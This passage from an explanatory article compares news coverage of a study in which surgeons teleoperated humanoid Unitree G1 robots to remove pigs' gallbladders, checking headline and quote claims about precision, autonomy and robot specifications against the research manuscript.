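| Fox News | surgeons, unnamed | worked with the first robot in the second operation |

### Which surgeon was at the console?

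The differing accounts of who the console surgeon was may not conflict, if Liu and Broderick each controlled one of the two humanoids. The release also says only that Liu teleoperated the robot "during the study", which included practice tasks as well as the pig operations.

Both surgeons talk as if they had operated. Broderick told Cockerill that the humanoid "felt very similar to operating with commercially available robotics", and Liu also described performing surgery with it. The manuscript lists both among the authors credited with the experiments but doesn't specify who did what, so it remains unclear who operated.

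### "Just as precise" or less accurate?

The clearest contradiction is between two senior authors. According to UC San Diego, Liu believes an operation through a humanoid is "just as precise" as one through a surgical robot. Yip told Oitzman that the humanoid "will not be as accurate as a da Vinci robot" but was accurate enough to complete the operation. Oitzman included both statements in the article without commenting on the conflict.

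Liu's exact words are uncertain. The release paraphrases Liu, but Oitzman prints the paraphrase twice as a direct quotation. The university's writer may have shortened a narrower remark, for example that both kinds of robot let surgeons work more precisely than they can by hand. Liu and Broderick both told Cockerill something similar. Cockerill reports them as saying that the humanoid improved precision and reduced fatigue, as existing surgical robots do.

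Engineers also distinguish precision (how closely repeated movements agree) from accuracy (how close they come to the target). In the bench tests, the G1 made similar errors each time it traced a circle, so it might be called more precise than accurate. But the team did not run the same test on a da Vinci, so the results cannot establish that the two robots are equally precise.

In the ring transfer practice task, people scored about the same on the G1 as on the dVRK, an old research robot. In the peg transfer task, surgeons made nearly five times as many errors with the G1 as with the da Vinci Xi, which hospitals use today. These results give Liu's statement some support if the G1 is compared with the dVRK, but they favour Yip's view if it is compared with the Xi.

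The claim about fatigue depends on what the G1 is compared with. The senior surgeons found the peg transfer less physically demanding with the G1 than with unfamiliar hand-held instruments, but more demanding than with the Xi. According to the paper, the G1's limited movement and strength and its frequent recalibrations also "increased both cognitive and operational burden".

### Other differences from the manuscript

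The release describes controlling a humanoid as more natural, especially for people who have not trained on specialised systems. The console surgeon's high rating for intuitiveness after the pig operations fits that description, but participants in the practice tasks found the controls less intuitive than the da Vinci's.

The release also gives the robot's height as 5 feet (1.52 m) and its weight as 60 pounds (27 kg). Unitree's figures for the G1 are 1.32 m and about 35 kg with the battery. The difference has little effect on the surgical results, but the release's figures make the robot sound closer to human size and easier to carry than it is. The Next Web and Fox News repeated the university's figures, but Li took the 35 kg weight from Unitree's website.

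The release acknowledges that the operations took much longer than with specialised robots, whereas in the manuscript the authors emphasise how efficiently the surgeon worked at the console. But the release adds that the first robotic laparoscopic operation took six hours and that such an operation now takes 30 minutes. Thirty minutes is closer to a surgeon's average time at the console with the da Vinci Si or Xi than to the length of the whole operation.

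### What the headlines said about robots "performing" surgery

Many headlines presented the robots as the surgeons, though nearly all of the articles explained somewhere that people controlled the robots. The manuscript uses similar language. A caption describes "humanoids performing" the operations, and the text calls both cases "completed robotically". Surgeons understand this as shorthand, because they also call a da Vinci operation robotic surgery. Other readers are more likely to imagine a machine acting alone, particularly one with a head and two arms.

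The ABC News article is the easiest to misread in that way. It describes one operation as "led by a humanoid robot and assisted by a surgeon", although the surgeon at the console led it. Only the captions mention that surgeons guided the robots.

Ars Technica's *Humanoid robots controlled by surgeons did world-first operation on live pigs* (2026) was much clearer about the surgeons' control, stating it in the headline and ruling out "autonomous machines capable of replacing human doctors" in the first sentence. Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Controlled By Surgeons Did World-First Operation On Live Pigs* repeated the headline and opening. The Next Web wrote in its headline that robots removed organs, but explained directly below it that "a human drove every move".

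Some headlines were simply wrong:

- Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, has a subheading which explains that surgeons controlled the robots. Surgeons had also placed the ports, and a surgeon or clinical fellow assisted at the table.
- Nikitas (2026), in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπαίνει στο χειρουργείο*, announces in Greek that artificial intelligence is entering the operating room. The software that positioned the instruments solved geometric equations to follow a surgeon's hands, and made no surgical decisions.
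- Fox News calls the operation the "first-ever remote surgery", but its own article mentions a surgeon in London who removed a patient's prostate cancer from 1,500 miles away. The privacy concerns in the headline relate to AI robots more generally, including an $8,000 robot for household chores.
- Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robots just helped perform live surgeries for the first time* has a sensible headline, but its subheading has people and robots working together "to save a life". The pigs were experimental animals, and the manuscript does not report whether they survived.

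Curl's mistake matters most for the argument that humanoids could bring surgery to places without surgeons. The team relied on several doctors in the room. The study would have been strong evidence for that argument if no doctors had been present.

### Credit for work done by hand

Even the outlets that best explained human control sometimes credited the robots with too much of the work. Fox News reports that the humanoids "helped place clips", although a person placed them by hand. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree G1 Humanoids Perform Teleoperated Pig Surgery*, which summarises a *Forbes* article, also lists clipping among the robots' tasks, but it explains that surgeons fully controlled the robots and that a tether kept the robots from falling into the operating area.

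Readers of the manuscript can easily make this mistake because its figure on the humanoid operations includes pictures of the clipping. They learn that the robot did not do the clipping only if they notice a separate sentence about the missing clip applier.

The Next Web twice describes the robot as holding a blade, first a scalpel and then a knife. This may be a figure of speech, but it suggests that the robot cut the animal open. Surgeons made the first cuts by hand when they placed the ports, and the robot then worked through those ports with laparoscopic instruments. The article also treats the G1's optional dexterous hands as necessary for surgery, but the San Diego system replaced them with fixed mounts.

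The article also describes the robot's delay as "hundreds of milliseconds", which would make a reader think the robot responded much more slowly than it did. The team measured a delay of about 156 milliseconds, just above the 150 that the article gives as the surgeons' preferred limit.

### A Chinese robot in an American operating room

Neither the university's release nor ABC News mentions Unitree, the G1 or China. Both use the robot's nickname, Surgie. Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* put the robot's origin in the headline. Shi's article opens with a Chinese-made robot "taking the place of the lead surgeon" and explains in the next sentence that two surgeons controlled it. Shi describes one gallbladder removal, not two.

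Li, writing in China's state-run *Global Times*, went further in presenting the study as a success for Chinese industry. The article praises the "overwhelming edges" of Chinese-made robots in cost, size and adaptability, and counts their dexterous hands among the advantages, though the surgical G1 did not use any. Li also misidentifies the comparison robot in the peg transfer as the dVRK, an old research system. The G1 actually fell short of the da Vinci Xi, a current commercial robot.

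Even so, Li gives one of the most complete accounts of the operations. The article covers the single console surgeon, the bile spill, the bleeding and what the authors call "a distinct gap between technical feasibility and clinical readiness". American outlets that mentioned none of these details were not necessarily more reliable, even though they had less interest in promoting the robot. Fox News and The Next Web both identified the robot as a Unitree G1, but emphasised its low price more than its country of origin.

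### Comment from outside the team

None of these articles quotes a surgeon or roboticist independent of the study. Most quote only Yip, Liu, Broderick or Thareja. The Next Web refers to the opinion of "most robotics researchers" without naming any. The American College of Surgeons' article quotes nobody and notes that two of the study's authors, Jacobsen and Broderick, are Fellows of the College. It concludes that humanoids can achieve the precision that complex keyhole surgery requires, which is a broad claim to base on two gallbladder removals.

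Referees will have reviewed the paper for *Nature*, but the coverage does not include their opinions. An outside surgeon could have watched the detailed video and judged whether the critical view of safety was convincing and whether the instruments handled the tissue gently, and an outside engineer could have asked about the force at the ports.

Only Li's article includes comments from named or identifiable people outside the team. A Unitree spokesperson confirmed that the robot was a G1 and commented on what the operation would show "if the surgery is true". That wording suggests that the company was not closely involved in the study, though it has an obvious interest in the result.

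The other is Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. Chen considers the study a landmark because it points towards replacing specialised surgical robots with general-purpose ones, without separate medical hardware. The San Diego team still had to build mounts and jaw motors, and would need a sterile barrier and a clip applier to operate on people. Chen expects humanoids to take at least another five to ten years to reach the operating room, where they would first hold cameras and tissue and later do the lead surgeon's work.
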